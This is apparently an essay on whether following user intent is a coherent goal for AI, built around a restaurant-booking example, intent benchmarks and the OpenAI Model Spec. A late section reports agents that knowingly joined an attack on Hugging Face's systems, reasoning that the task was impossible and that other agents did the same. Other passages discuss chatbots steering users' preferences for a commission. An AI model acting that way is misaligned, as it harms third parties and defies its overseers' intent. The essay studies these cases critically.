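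The original Bob would score all four steps at −400 and the changed Bob would score them at +400, so the verdict depends on which Bob judges them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts, and find that each can either encourage harmful influence or make a system too cautious to be useful. If only the original Bob's judgement counts, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the system draw him back to his old beliefs whenever he began to doubt them. A stricter rule permits only what every possible Bob would prefer to inaction, so in this example the system does nothing.

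We can't conclude from the numbers alone that the influence is bad, as Carroll and colleagues point out. The numbers would be the same if the system had nagged Bob into taking piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved.

The example also shows a risk in rewarding an AI for each intent a user discovers. Kim and colleagues count intents in a simulator, where the tree limits what the simulated user can come to want. If a developer counted every new requirement real users expressed, a model could score well by giving people wants they had no disposition to form.

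### When is it help and when is it steering?

Bob had an earlier preference, so we can see that the system went against it. Suppose instead that the manager uses a chatbot to plan the next team dinner and has no idea what kind of food she wants. The chatbot recommends a trattoria whose owner pays a commission to the company that runs the chatbot. She likes the look of the place and books it. The chatbot has not gone against anything she had already decided, but it is natural to suspect that it steered her.

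She may well approve of the choice afterwards, but so does Bob, and people approve of AI text rather easily. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each statement. An AI model then received only one of these three and wrote a paragraph, which the participants had to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. Even when the model received only a rating from 0 to 100 and had to supply the reasons itself, they changed fewer than 30% of the paragraphs.

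Those participants may have agreed with the new reasons, but they had written down their own shortly before. The manager has no such record to compare with, so her later approval is weak evidence that the chatbot helped her. If she came to regret the choice, that would be stronger evidence about whether it did.

Showing her more options would leave more of the decision to her. Ram and colleagues note that when users choose from what a system offers, a different set of options would have produced a different intent. *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot interface that makes it easier to keep alternatives open by letting people branch off from any message and compare the results on a map of the conversation. In a five-day trial, 24 people used the map to explore alternatives, though some found it hard to tell how much of the earlier conversation a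 branch had kept.

The number of options matters less than how they differ. A list of twelve Italian restaurants would give the manager little chance to discover that she would prefer a curry. Kim and colleagues found that even models trained to offer alternatives produced ones too similar to help. Good options would differ in ways she might care about, and she would be able to add her own. But somebody still has to choose the options and their order, and either choice can affect what she ends up wanting.

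Perhaps the trouble is that she doesn't know about the commission. Telling her would let her look elsewhere, and a record of which ideas came from the chatbot would help for the same reason. But Digital Watch reports that in the experiments with slanted writing tools, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed the slant, disliked it and argued against it, and so ended up writing about the points the tool had raised. Unnoticed influence also isn't always steering, since a good teacher can shape a student's interests without the student realising how.

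We could also ask whether she would have wanted the same thing after using a different chatbot. This is the best of the four tests for detecting influence, and the experiments on slanted writing tools used a version of it. If she would want to share dishes whichever chatbot she used, that detail was unformed, and the chatbot helped her form it. If her preference would vary with the chatbot, the detail was path-dependent, and the chatbot was part of the reason for her answer.

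It isn't always wrong for an AI to be part of the reason a user wants something, though. Two honest friends might get the manager excited about different restaurants. Two chatbots might also agree only because they have the same slant, so the comparison should include people who decide without any AI. The comparison can't settle a single case, because by the time the manager tries a second chatbot, she has already seen the trattoria. Researchers can only compare groups of people, which shows how much a system influences its users in general.

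All four tests are about the manager, but the honest friends and the chatbot differ in why they recommend a restaurant. The manager has no view about food, but some of her needs are already settled, because she has a train to catch and one of her colleagues is vegetarian. If the chatbot picked the trattoria because it serves vegetarian food near the station, it helped her, even if it showed her no other options, but if it picked the trattoria for the commission, it steered her, even if she is just as pleased.

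An investigator can check this without knowing what the manager would otherwise have wanted. The investigator could remove the commission, keep the manager's needs the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. Then the investigator could change the needs and see whether the recommendation changes to suit them. Bob's system has no commission, but it would fail a similar check because it would stop showing him conspiracy theories if they didn't make him easier to please later.

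This check can't determine which restaurant a chatbot should recommend when several suit her needs equally well. The chatbot then has to choose on some basis unrelated to her needs, even if it's only the order of a list. It can still show her the others and tell her that it had no particular reason for putting the trattoria first.

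## How can intent-following be tested when there may be no right answer?

A tester grading a chatbot that books the trattoria needs to know what the manager wanted. Researchers usually avoid this problem by starting with the answer. They take a fully specified task, rewrite it as a vague request, and have a language model play a user who knows the original. The system under test can question this simulated user, and it passes if it works out the original task.

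### Recovering a hidden task

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) builds tests of this kind from three existing benchmarks, which cover online shopping, professional work and command-line tasks. In one shopping task, the original request is to buy a particular toy excavator for children aged three and over, and the vaguest version is "I need something to keep him busy".

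A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical description of someone who has to act without seeing everything that matters. Here the situation at turn *t* has three parts:

*s*ₜ = (*x*\*, *i*ₜ, *h*ₜ).

The original task, *x*\*, never changes. The user's current intent, *i*ₜ, starts out vague, and a language model makes it more specific as the conversation goes on, much as Kim and colleagues' simulated users discovered what they wanted. The assistant sees only *h*ₜ, the conversation so far. On each turn it sends a message and decides whether to keep talking or start the task.

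After each turn, the researchers separately ask the assistant to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is the original. For the toy, the other 14 are products from the same Amazon search. The main score is how often the assistant ranks the original first when it stops talking. Random guessing would give 6.7%. With the vaguest requests, 14 models scored as follows:

| Kind of task | Average | Best model |
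|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 53.9% |
| Professional work | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| Computer commands | 32.2% | 61.2% |

The researchers turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. Several of the models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have stronger successors. Some models asked almost no questions, and GPT-5.4 usually started the task after one or two turns.

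Fifty people then took the assistant's place for five of the products, with a more specific opening request. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model. When the models guessed from the people's conversations, their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The people therefore did better mainly because of how they drew out information, not how they interpreted the replies.

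Reinforcement learning raised the shopping score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 15.2% to 23.6%, which is still below the human score. It had a larger effect on the model's confidence. The share of conversations that ended with the model confidently wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%, while the share in which it was wrong but unsure rose from 32.0% to 57.5%. That is an improvement if the uncertainty changes how the model responds, for example by leading it to tell the user that its answer is a guess.

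To check the simulated user, Dai and colleagues recruited shoppers who each named something they had already bought on Amazon. Three models tried to identify these products by talking either to the shoppers or to simulated users assigned the same products. The models succeeded 40.9% of the time with the real shoppers and 42.0% with the simulated ones, and the conversations were about equally long.

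But the real shoppers all had a specific product in mind. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reproduce the vaguest intents in real people, and that their simulator leaves out genuine uncertainty about what to buy. Their check supports the simulator as a model of people who haven't stated every detail of what they want, but it provides no evidence about people who have decided only that they want something to keep a child busy.

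### Users who misspeak and change their minds

The simulated users in these tests describe their goals vaguely but not wrongly, and their goals don't change. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) dropped both restrictions. They represent an intent as a task plus a set of conditions. For example, one simulated shopper wants women's jeans that are black, wide-leg, regular fit and size 3X-Large, with tummy control, for under $20.

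A language model then writes a request that misrepresents the intent in one of eleven ways. The request might leave out the price limit, name the wrong feature, or ask for straight jeans on the assumption that the shop has no wide-leg ones. A program checks that the mistake has the expected effect. For example, 14 purchases meet all the conditions for the jeans, but 25 do if the price limit is missing.

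The standard user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question costs 2 points and each rejected purchase costs 4. The user may also change a condition, such as the colour, without saying so, as patience runs down or because a question made them reconsider. The system has to infer the change from later replies, and a program checks its final action against the user's latest intent.

The main experiments used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with several methods for deciding when to ask. The table shows average scores out of 100. The shopping scores include partial credit.

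| Kind of task | Never asks | Told to ask when unsure | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Retail customer service | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| Airline customer service | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

Asking questions helped much more in customer service than in shopping. Systems still often missed changes of intent. When a change altered the right answer, 72% of the failures by the retail system that asked questions would have satisfied the intent the user had just given up.

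The scores also depend heavily on the simulated user's character. The same retail system scored 41.3 with users who avoid committing themselves and 77.3 with users who rely on others for guidance. A single score therefore reflects the kind of user the researchers chose as well as the model's ability.

Misunderstandings like these also occur outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial AI agent platform. Among the sessions on which two AI judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted.

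### Marked wrong for an acceptable choice

Both benchmarks have a complete right answer at every moment, even when the simulated user has not yet thought of it or said it. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users can change their minds, but a program does this by replacing one complete intent with another. When a question triggers a change, the program picks the new intent at random from the valid alternatives so that the system cannot steer the user towards a particular one. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes the main difficulty of path-dependent details, that the user's answer depends on what the system has shown.

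Treating every open detail as an unexpressed preference can penalise a good choice. Suppose a real parent asks for something to keep a child busy and would be happy with any sturdy truck. If the hidden answer in the shopping test is the excavator, a model that picks a different sturdy truck gets no credit for an exact match, even though it has done what the parent asked.

Dai and colleagues also report a graded score, which they use for training:

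1.5 × (1 − (position of the original − 1)/14) − 0.02 × number of turns.

A model that ranks the excavator second after five turns gets 1.5 × 13/14 − 0.1 ≈ 1.29, not far below the 1.40 for ranking it first. But it gets 1.29 whether its first choice was a nearly identical truck or something useless to a three-year-old. The choice of score also changes who does best. People beat every model on exact matches, but on the graded score they averaged 0.64, below all 14 models, whose averages ranged from 0.70 to 1.10.

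The online shop in the other benchmark is less strict, since any of the 14 suitable pairs of jeans passes. But a program, rather than a shopper, set the $20 limit. It used the second multiple of $10 above the price of the product the task was based on. A real shopper who asked for jeans "that fit my budget" might happily pay $22.

Programming tasks have the same problem. A request to return the *n*th term of a sequence doesn't settle whether to count from zero or one, but a hidden test may accept only one convention. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, wrote 40 tasks that each leave one such choice open, with two reference programs that differ only on that point. AI models wrote 600 sets of tests for these tasks, and 42.7% contained no test that could tell the two programs apart. Anyone relying on those tests would not notice that the model had made a choice.

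*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids some of these unfair penalties by leaving out questions with one overwhelmingly likely reading and questions whose answer would be the same whichever reading the user chose. This excludes many details the user doesn't care about, but it also excludes cases in which a good assistant would do the task without asking, and some systems need testing on those. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, found that letting an AI engineering agent ask questions corrected its remaining errors, but the agent also asked about briefs that were already complete.

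### When more labels don't bring agreement

Researchers who study how computers understand language have faced a similar problem for years. They usually choose the right label for a sentence by asking several people and taking the majority view, assuming the others made mistakes.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether people disagree about what a sentence implies only through carelessness. They asked people to read one sentence and use a slider to show how likely a second sentence was to be true. After removing unreliable answers, they had 496 pairs of sentences with an average of 39 judgments each. If carelessness were the only cause of disagreement, the judgments for each pair should scatter around a single value. They did for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second cluster. For example, people disagreed about whether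 swatting something has to be forceful.

The clusters found in one part of the data generally also predicted held-out judgments, so collecting more labels would probably reproduce the split. In a separate experiment, disagreement rose with more context. The variance of people's ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

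*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of extra evidence. Five annotators judged each of 225 statements against a photograph's caption and later against the photograph itself. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 statements and increased it on 85. When the annotators split three to two, their average confidence was still about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed, which indicates that many of them were not just guessing.

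Annotators also disagree on the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. One response is to stop assuming that each example has a single true label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model in which annotators can hold different views of the right label and can also misreport their own views.

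These studies show that a majority vote can hide a real division among readers, but not whether a speaker had decided what she meant. The manager's colleagues might be split over which Friday she had in mind even though she had chosen the date. Or they might all expect an Italian restaurant when she had never thought about the cuisine.

### What should count as a pass?

A tester could accept any outcome that fits the request, as the online shop does with jeans. A model could also present several possible readings, like the one described in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which lists different interpretations of a question with an answer to each. This works better for questions than for bookings, because an assistant shouldn't reserve three tables to cover three readings. Accepting any outcome that fits also lets a system pass by guessing. If the manager has firmly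 decided on the trattoria but her message would also fit the bistro, a system that books the bistro passes.

Asking the actual user would catch that mistake if she is frank. But users also accept things they did not want, as Clark did with his Earl Grey. They may also reject a booking because the food was bad, even if the booking was what they asked for. Mitsui's method reduces the second problem by asking before the system builds anything. It finds an input on which two programs give different results, shows both results to a person, and turns the person's choice into a test. That test is fair to any program written afterwards, but it can't show that the person had a view before seeing the options.

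The tester might instead ask several people what the request means. If they agreed, the tester would learn the usual reading, which may not be this user's. *FinInteract* (2026) pairs each financial question with a default answer and the answer the user intended. The same outputs from GPT-4o, an older model, scored 37.0% against the default answers and 12.1% against the intended ones. Annotators who saw just the question and the source passage recorded the default as correct 66% of the time.

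A more refined version would score a model on how well it predicts the way opinion divides. But *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that such scores measure how closely predictions match the spread of human labels, not how good the model's decisions are. A model that correctly predicts that 60% of colleagues would choose Italian and 40% a curry still has to decide which restaurant to book.

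Suppose the manager's message fits both the trattoria and the bistro, the tester has made the trattoria the hidden answer, and most of her colleagues would choose the bistro. A system shows her the bistro first and books it when she doesn't object. The verdict depends on the scoring rule and sometimes on what she had in mind:

| What the manager had in mind | Exact match | Any outcome that fits | Her acceptance | Colleagues' majority |
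|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trattoria | fail | pass | fail, if she is frank | pass |
| Either would do | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Undecided, and would take whichever she saw first | fail | pass | pass | pass |

None of the rules separates the last two rows. To separate them, a tester would need to take a group of users with similar requests and show half of them the trattoria first. If most people took whichever restaurant came first, the system's choice of order would be determining their choice. The tester could then check whether the system told users that it had made a choice for them or claimed to have found what they wanted.

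Real users could also write down in advance what they had decided and what they would refuse. The tester would then mark a system down for breaking anything on the list, but not for its other choices. Writing the list might lead people to decide things they had left open, and the list would leave out things they had never considered but would certainly refuse. The manager probably wouldn't think to write "no food poisoning", so a system could book a restaurant with a record of it and still pass.

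## Is "do what the user intends" a well-defined goal for an AI?

A system that books the restaurant with the food-poisoning record passes the test but doesn't do what the manager wanted. Developers usually state their goal in terms of what the user wants. In the best-known version, from 2018, Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This property is now called *intent alignment*.

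Christiano's definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. Suppose A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H would rather have oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it is only mistaken about what H wants. By the same standard, an assistant that takes "nice" to mean "expensive" can be aligned, but a chatbot that picks the trattoria for the commission isn't. Christiano conceded that "what H wants" was unclear and considered clarifying it part of the problem.

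In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things that an AI might be aligned with. They can lead to different bookings:

| Target | What the AI does | What this could mean for the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | anywhere that fits the words of the message |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means it to do | a restaurant, because she wasn't asking for a bowling alley |
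| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour suggests she prefers | the place near the office that she has booked for two years |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | the place she would pick after reading every menu |
| Interests | what is best for her | perhaps an early table, so that she gets some sleep |
| Values | what it morally ought to do | perhaps a restaurant that pays its staff well |

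The second row is closest to intent alignment, though Christiano's word "wants" is loose enough to cover the third and fourth as well. Critics of the goal doubt that an AI can follow the second row without being forced to follow the fourth.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment in situations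 their instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to unsettled intent. The passage says that a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases its users didn't anticipate, but it also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone "really" wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Likewise, while the manager was on the plane, the assistant should not have treated its guess about the tram as the manager's decision.

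The user's intent is one of several that count. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits both set. *Our approach to the model spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI therefore mostly avoids Gabriel's last row, except where it sets firm limits on harm.

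OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, but the document is evidence of what the company is aiming for. Critics argue that the aim itself makes no sense.

### Does the goal turn into a different one?

Their argument begins with the gaps in ordinary instructions. An AI has to fill each gap using its own judgment or ask. If it uses its judgment, it has to decide how much to do, how far to go and what to sacrifice in ways that the people in charge would endorse. If it asks, the reply will have gaps too, and the AI still has to decide when to stop asking. Instructions also conflict. Someone who wants a program to be both fast and easy to maintain may not have said how much speed to give up when she can't have both. If a request would have consequences that horrify the person who made it, the AI has to distinguish what she wants now from what she would stand by later.

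An AI that did all this perfectly would in effect be following people's extrapolated volition, the goal Yudkowsky proposed. An AI that did it less than perfectly would eventually fill a gap in a way the person would reject. So the critics conclude that intent alignment either becomes a much more ambitious goal or fails.

A defender can narrow the goal to carrying out the instructions a person gives now, as she means them now, wherever she has formed an intention. This excludes most of the distant future, about which people have few worked-out intentions for an AI to follow. The manager has an intention about Friday's dinner, but probably none about how the team should spend its evenings over the next five years. On this view, an AI that planned all those evenings would not be following her intent.

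This restriction gives up a lot, but it answers much of the argument, because an AI doesn't have to fill every gap as the person would on reflection, or keep asking until no gaps are left. Many gaps concern details she doesn't care about. Suppose the assistant asks how far people are willing to travel, and the manager says, "Half an hour at most." She hasn't said whether that includes waiting for the tram. If he has found a bistro ten minutes away, he doesn't need to ask which she meant, because it is near enough either way.

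But the restriction doesn't settle whose instructions count. Suppose a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which a company instructs its AI. If the AI obeys, it serves whoever controls the channel. If it refuses, it must be relying on a view of what the company wants that didn't come through the channel. Refusing need not involve much extrapolation, though critics see it as a return to that approach. An assistant who gets a message from his manager's account telling him to send money to a stranger can suspect that she didn't write it, and call her to check, without knowing what she would want after years of reflection.

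### Calling a harm unintended

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises the different problem that people can adjust their account of an intention after they see what happened. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After a failure, an investigator can usually find one of these that the AI didn't satisfy. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention independently of the outcome, investigators can call almost any harm unintended, and "misaligned" means little more than that something went wrong.

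Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2000. Judged by what people knew and intended at the time, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a standard based on consequences would classify it as misaligned in retrospect, and it is unclear how many years of consequences such a standard should include. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known when acting. Großmann recommends that developers likewise judge an AI against intentions or other targets fixed in advance.

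An unintended result shows that a helper departed from someone's intent only if that person's plans ruled the result out. Suppose the assistant books a restaurant on the tram line, and the tram breaks down and strands the team for an hour. The manager didn't intend that, but the assistant hasn't gone against her intent, because nothing in her plans ruled out a tram that might break down. If he books the bistro for Thursday, he has gone against it, because she had already decided on Friday.

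As the food-poisoning case shows, fixing an intention in advance can't mean writing all of it down. An investigator can still discover afterwards that a booking went against the manager's intent, as long as the manager was already disposed to refuse it when the assistant made it. Given what the choice-blindness studies found, her train ticket and diary are better evidence of that disposition than her later account.

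Großmann also argues that a target set in advance may shift, because social norms change and AI systems can themselves change what people want. This is a serious problem for a system meant to follow a whole society's values for decades, but much less of one for a system making a booking for Friday.

### Principles have gaps too

Developers can write principles to guide an AI where users leave things open, but Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that principles leave things open too. The argument draws on hermeneutics, a theory of interpretation that began with the study of biblical and classical texts. A principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify which features of a case matter or how much weight to give it against "avoid harm", so applying it always takes further judgment.

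Razeghi relies on a study by Buyl and colleagues of the data that developers use to train chatbots, in which a person or a model picks the better of two responses. They sorted the choices into three groups. The manager's message can illustrate all three if we invent two principles, "save the user's time" and "let users make their own decisions":

| Group | The two responses | What the principles support |
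|---|---|---|
| Consensus | one books a table; the other books nothing and hides the menus | the first, on both principles |
| Conflict | one books the bistro; the other sends three menus | the first saves time; the second leaves her the decision |
| Indifference | both send the same menus, in different fonts | neither |

A large share of the real data fell into the second and third groups. Labels in those groups record the labellers' own decisions, but they look exactly like labels that follow from the principles. Buyl and colleagues warn that developers can therefore say a system follows a list of principles when the labellers decided many of the cases.

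They also found that labellers sometimes disagreed even when the principles all supported the same response. Razeghi describes these labellers as misreading or ignoring the principles. That description is fair, but it implies that the principles settled those cases, so the argument can't be that principles never decide a case.

Razeghi concludes that a test may miss much of how a model handles open details if it asks the model to judge responses that somebody else wrote. Many tests do this, and those responses may not resemble what the model would write itself. Given the manager's message, a model might ask a question, make a booking without comment, or announce that it has found exactly what she wanted. If 30% of its replies are of a kind that never appears among the stored responses, and the rest match them, its real failure rate could differ from the measured one by as much as 30 percentage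 points.

OpenAI's experience with its Model Spec supports part of this. Guo and Wolfe (2026) report in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that graders judged a model's compliance with the Spec more accurately when they also had rubrics for particular cases. The rubrics added something to the written principles, even though rubrics are also text that somebody has to interpret. Examples can help in the same way if they concern hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict.

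### Fair procedures and social roles

Some philosophers would give the AI a target that doesn't depend on one person's intentions. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed in 2025 that developers should align AI with principles produced by a fair process, since people disagree about values. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. The proposal is therefore incomplete, though people often accept a vote or a court's ruling without agreeing on a theory of fairness.

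Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences capture human values only in a limited way. They think an AI should meet the standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

Role standards are useful when the manager hasn't decided something. A good assistant tells her how late she can cancel, doesn't read her private letters to discover her budget, and admits when a choice was his own. None of this depends on what she had in mind about trams. But he can't learn from his role that she wants dinner on Friday. Following the standards of a good assistant requires him to find out what she intended, so role standards work alongside intent and can't replace it.

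### Three bookings, four readings

The critics are right that the manager's intent has no sharp edge. Whether that makes it useless as a goal depends on how many of the things a helper might do fall near the edge. Suppose she has decided on a team dinner on Friday and that four ways of understanding "not too far" fit everything else she has settled. The assistant is considering three bookings:

| Booking | At most 10 minutes away | At most 20 minutes | At most 30 minutes | Anywhere but the far side of the city |
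|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bistro, 10 minutes away, on Friday | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| A restaurant 25 minutes away by tram, on Friday | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | fits | fits |
| The bistro, on Thursday | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

An act is clearly within her intent if it fits every admissible interpretation and clearly outside it if it fits none. Only the second booking is borderline. The goal settles the first and third, and the assistant can judge them without knowing which interpretation is correct, even if none is.

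Most of what he could do in response to her message fits none of the four readings, such as booking a table for two, a restaurant in another country, or a dentist. Many other acts fit all four, such as booking the bistro for seven or half past seven, with one long table or two small ones.

Each detail that a request leaves open can reduce the number of actions that fit every reading of it, perhaps to none. If "nice" could mean either quiet or lively, no restaurant may satisfy both readings. The assistant then has to ask, or choose something the user can easily change. OpenAI (2025) discussed such a request, "clean up my desktop", in an earlier version of the Model Spec, and told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask. Moving the files into a new folder fits nearly anything the user could have meant, but deleting them fits far fewer of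 the possible meanings.

### A limit that the agents recognised

An AI can violate an intention even if nobody has defined that intention's exact limits. In 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that classed this as a misalignment incident. The agents had recognised that the attack was unintended but carried on. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

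The people who set the task had probably not decided about every tool and website that an agent might use, so some actions may have been borderline, but breaking into another company's systems was not. A clearer definition of intent would not obviously have prevented the attack, because the agents had already correctly judged that it was not what those people intended. By Christiano's definition, the agents failed because they were no longer trying to do what the people in charge wanted.

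An AI system's stated reasons aren't always a reliable guide to why it acts, so the remark about other agents may not explain why this one continued. The remark does show that the system could classify the action correctly. Großmann's general worry was that judgments about what was intended are reconstructed from the outcome, but this one was not, because the agent made the remark before it continued.

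### Acting when the facts run out

The restaurant on the tram line still needs a decision. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, considers how to act when an important question has no answer. An entirely selfish man, Alpha, is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Somebody will come out, whom we can call Omega, but the machine will change Alpha in such a way that it is indeterminate whether Omega is him. Before he goes in, Alpha can make a small investment that will make Omega rich, or spend the money on a party. Williams scores the results for Alpha like this:

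| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega isn't Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Have the party | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave him a 50% chance of survival, Alpha could work out the average result of each choice. Investing would be worth (100 − 100)/2 = 0 and the party (10 − 90)/2 = −40, so he should invest. But when it is indeterminate whether he survives, he has no such probability to use.

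Williams calls each acceptable way of settling an indeterminate question a *sharpening*. Omega is the same person as Alpha on one sharpening but not on the other. Under a rule called *Caprice*, an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may either invest or have the party. If we repeated the experiment many times, he could reasonably invest on some occasions and have the party on others.

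The philosopher Isaac Levi added a second step, which is roughly to choose the permitted act whose worst result is least bad. For Alpha that is the party, because −90 is better than −100. Williams suggests that Caprice could determine what is permissible, while Levi's rule describes how to avoid being reckless.

We can treat the admissible interpretations of the manager's message as sharpenings. Here are some invented scores for how well each booking would serve her:

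| Booking | If 25 minutes is too far | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant on the tram line | 2 | 9 |
| The bistro | 8 | 8 |
| The steakhouse | 1 | 3 |

Caprice permits the first two bookings and rules out the steakhouse, which isn't best on either reading. Levi's second step selects the bistro, since its worst score is 8 and the other's is 2. A helper has more reason than Alpha to take that step, because the manager will bear most of the consequences of a bad choice. But a system that always took it would be too cautious. It would choose a dull restaurant next door over a wonderful one slightly further away whenever the journey was too long on some reading of her words. Asking her is better if she is available.

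The assistant can still use probabilities when he doesn't know whether the manager has decided. If he thinks she probably has a firm limit of twenty minutes, he is uncertain about a fact and should weigh the chances. But if he knows she has settled on neither of two readings, he shouldn't give each a 50% chance of being what she meant.

An AI that makes many choices on someone's behalf also has to keep them consistent. It might treat twenty-five minutes away as close enough when it books the restaurant, and then as so far that it hires a minibus. Each choice is reasonable on some reading of the request, but no single reading supports both. According to Williams, the person choosing can avoid such conflicts either by remaining uncertain and keeping track of earlier choices, or by making a real judgment on an arbitrary basis and sticking to it. Keeping track is safer for an AI, because if it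 decided that the manager meant to count twenty-five minutes as close enough, it would be treating its own choice as hers.

### Where the goal gives the least guidance

A long task contains many more decisions than a dinner. An AI agent that spends a week building a booking system for the manager might make 100 choices that she never considered. If each independently had a 2% chance of being one she would object to, the chance that she would accept them all would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. She may also be unable to tell which ones to object to. In *Aligned to whom?*, the software engineer Lopopolo (2026) points out that people who build agents can specify and check the work they are expert in, but have to rely on the model's tendencies for everything else. An accountant, for example, might notice a strange way of recording refunds but miss a serious security flaw.

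Some of those 100 choices will be clearly within the manager's intent, and she can review the important ones if the agent reports them early. But later choices depend on earlier ones, so by Friday the plan that a feature has to fit may be one that the agent largely made on Tuesday. The agent can then follow every instruction she gave and still produce something she neither intended nor ruled out.

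Unforeseen situations cause trouble even in short tasks. Großmann describes an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve the way a drug binds to a protein. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, so the same knowledge could help somebody cause harm. The AI can rely on the fact that the company would surely refuse to help anyone make a weapon. But the company may never have considered whether to continue developing a valuable drug when the work slightly increases the risk. The AI can stop and tell the company what has changed. If it continues because it predicts the company would approve, it has made the decision itself.

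The goal is also poorly defined when the "user" is a group. OpenAI's order of priority determines which instruction prevails, but not what an instruction means if the people who wrote it had different cases in mind, like the survivors who wrote "everyone" on the beach. One member of a development team might want a booking assistant to save customers money, while another wants it to favour restaurants that pay commission. If their instructions say only to "recommend good restaurants", each member has an intention about the trattoria, but the team may not have a shared one. Studying the members' past behaviour won't supply it, even without the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with inferring one person's wants from behaviour. The team would have to discuss the commission and decide. Until it does, the assistant can at least tell customers that the trattoria pays commission.
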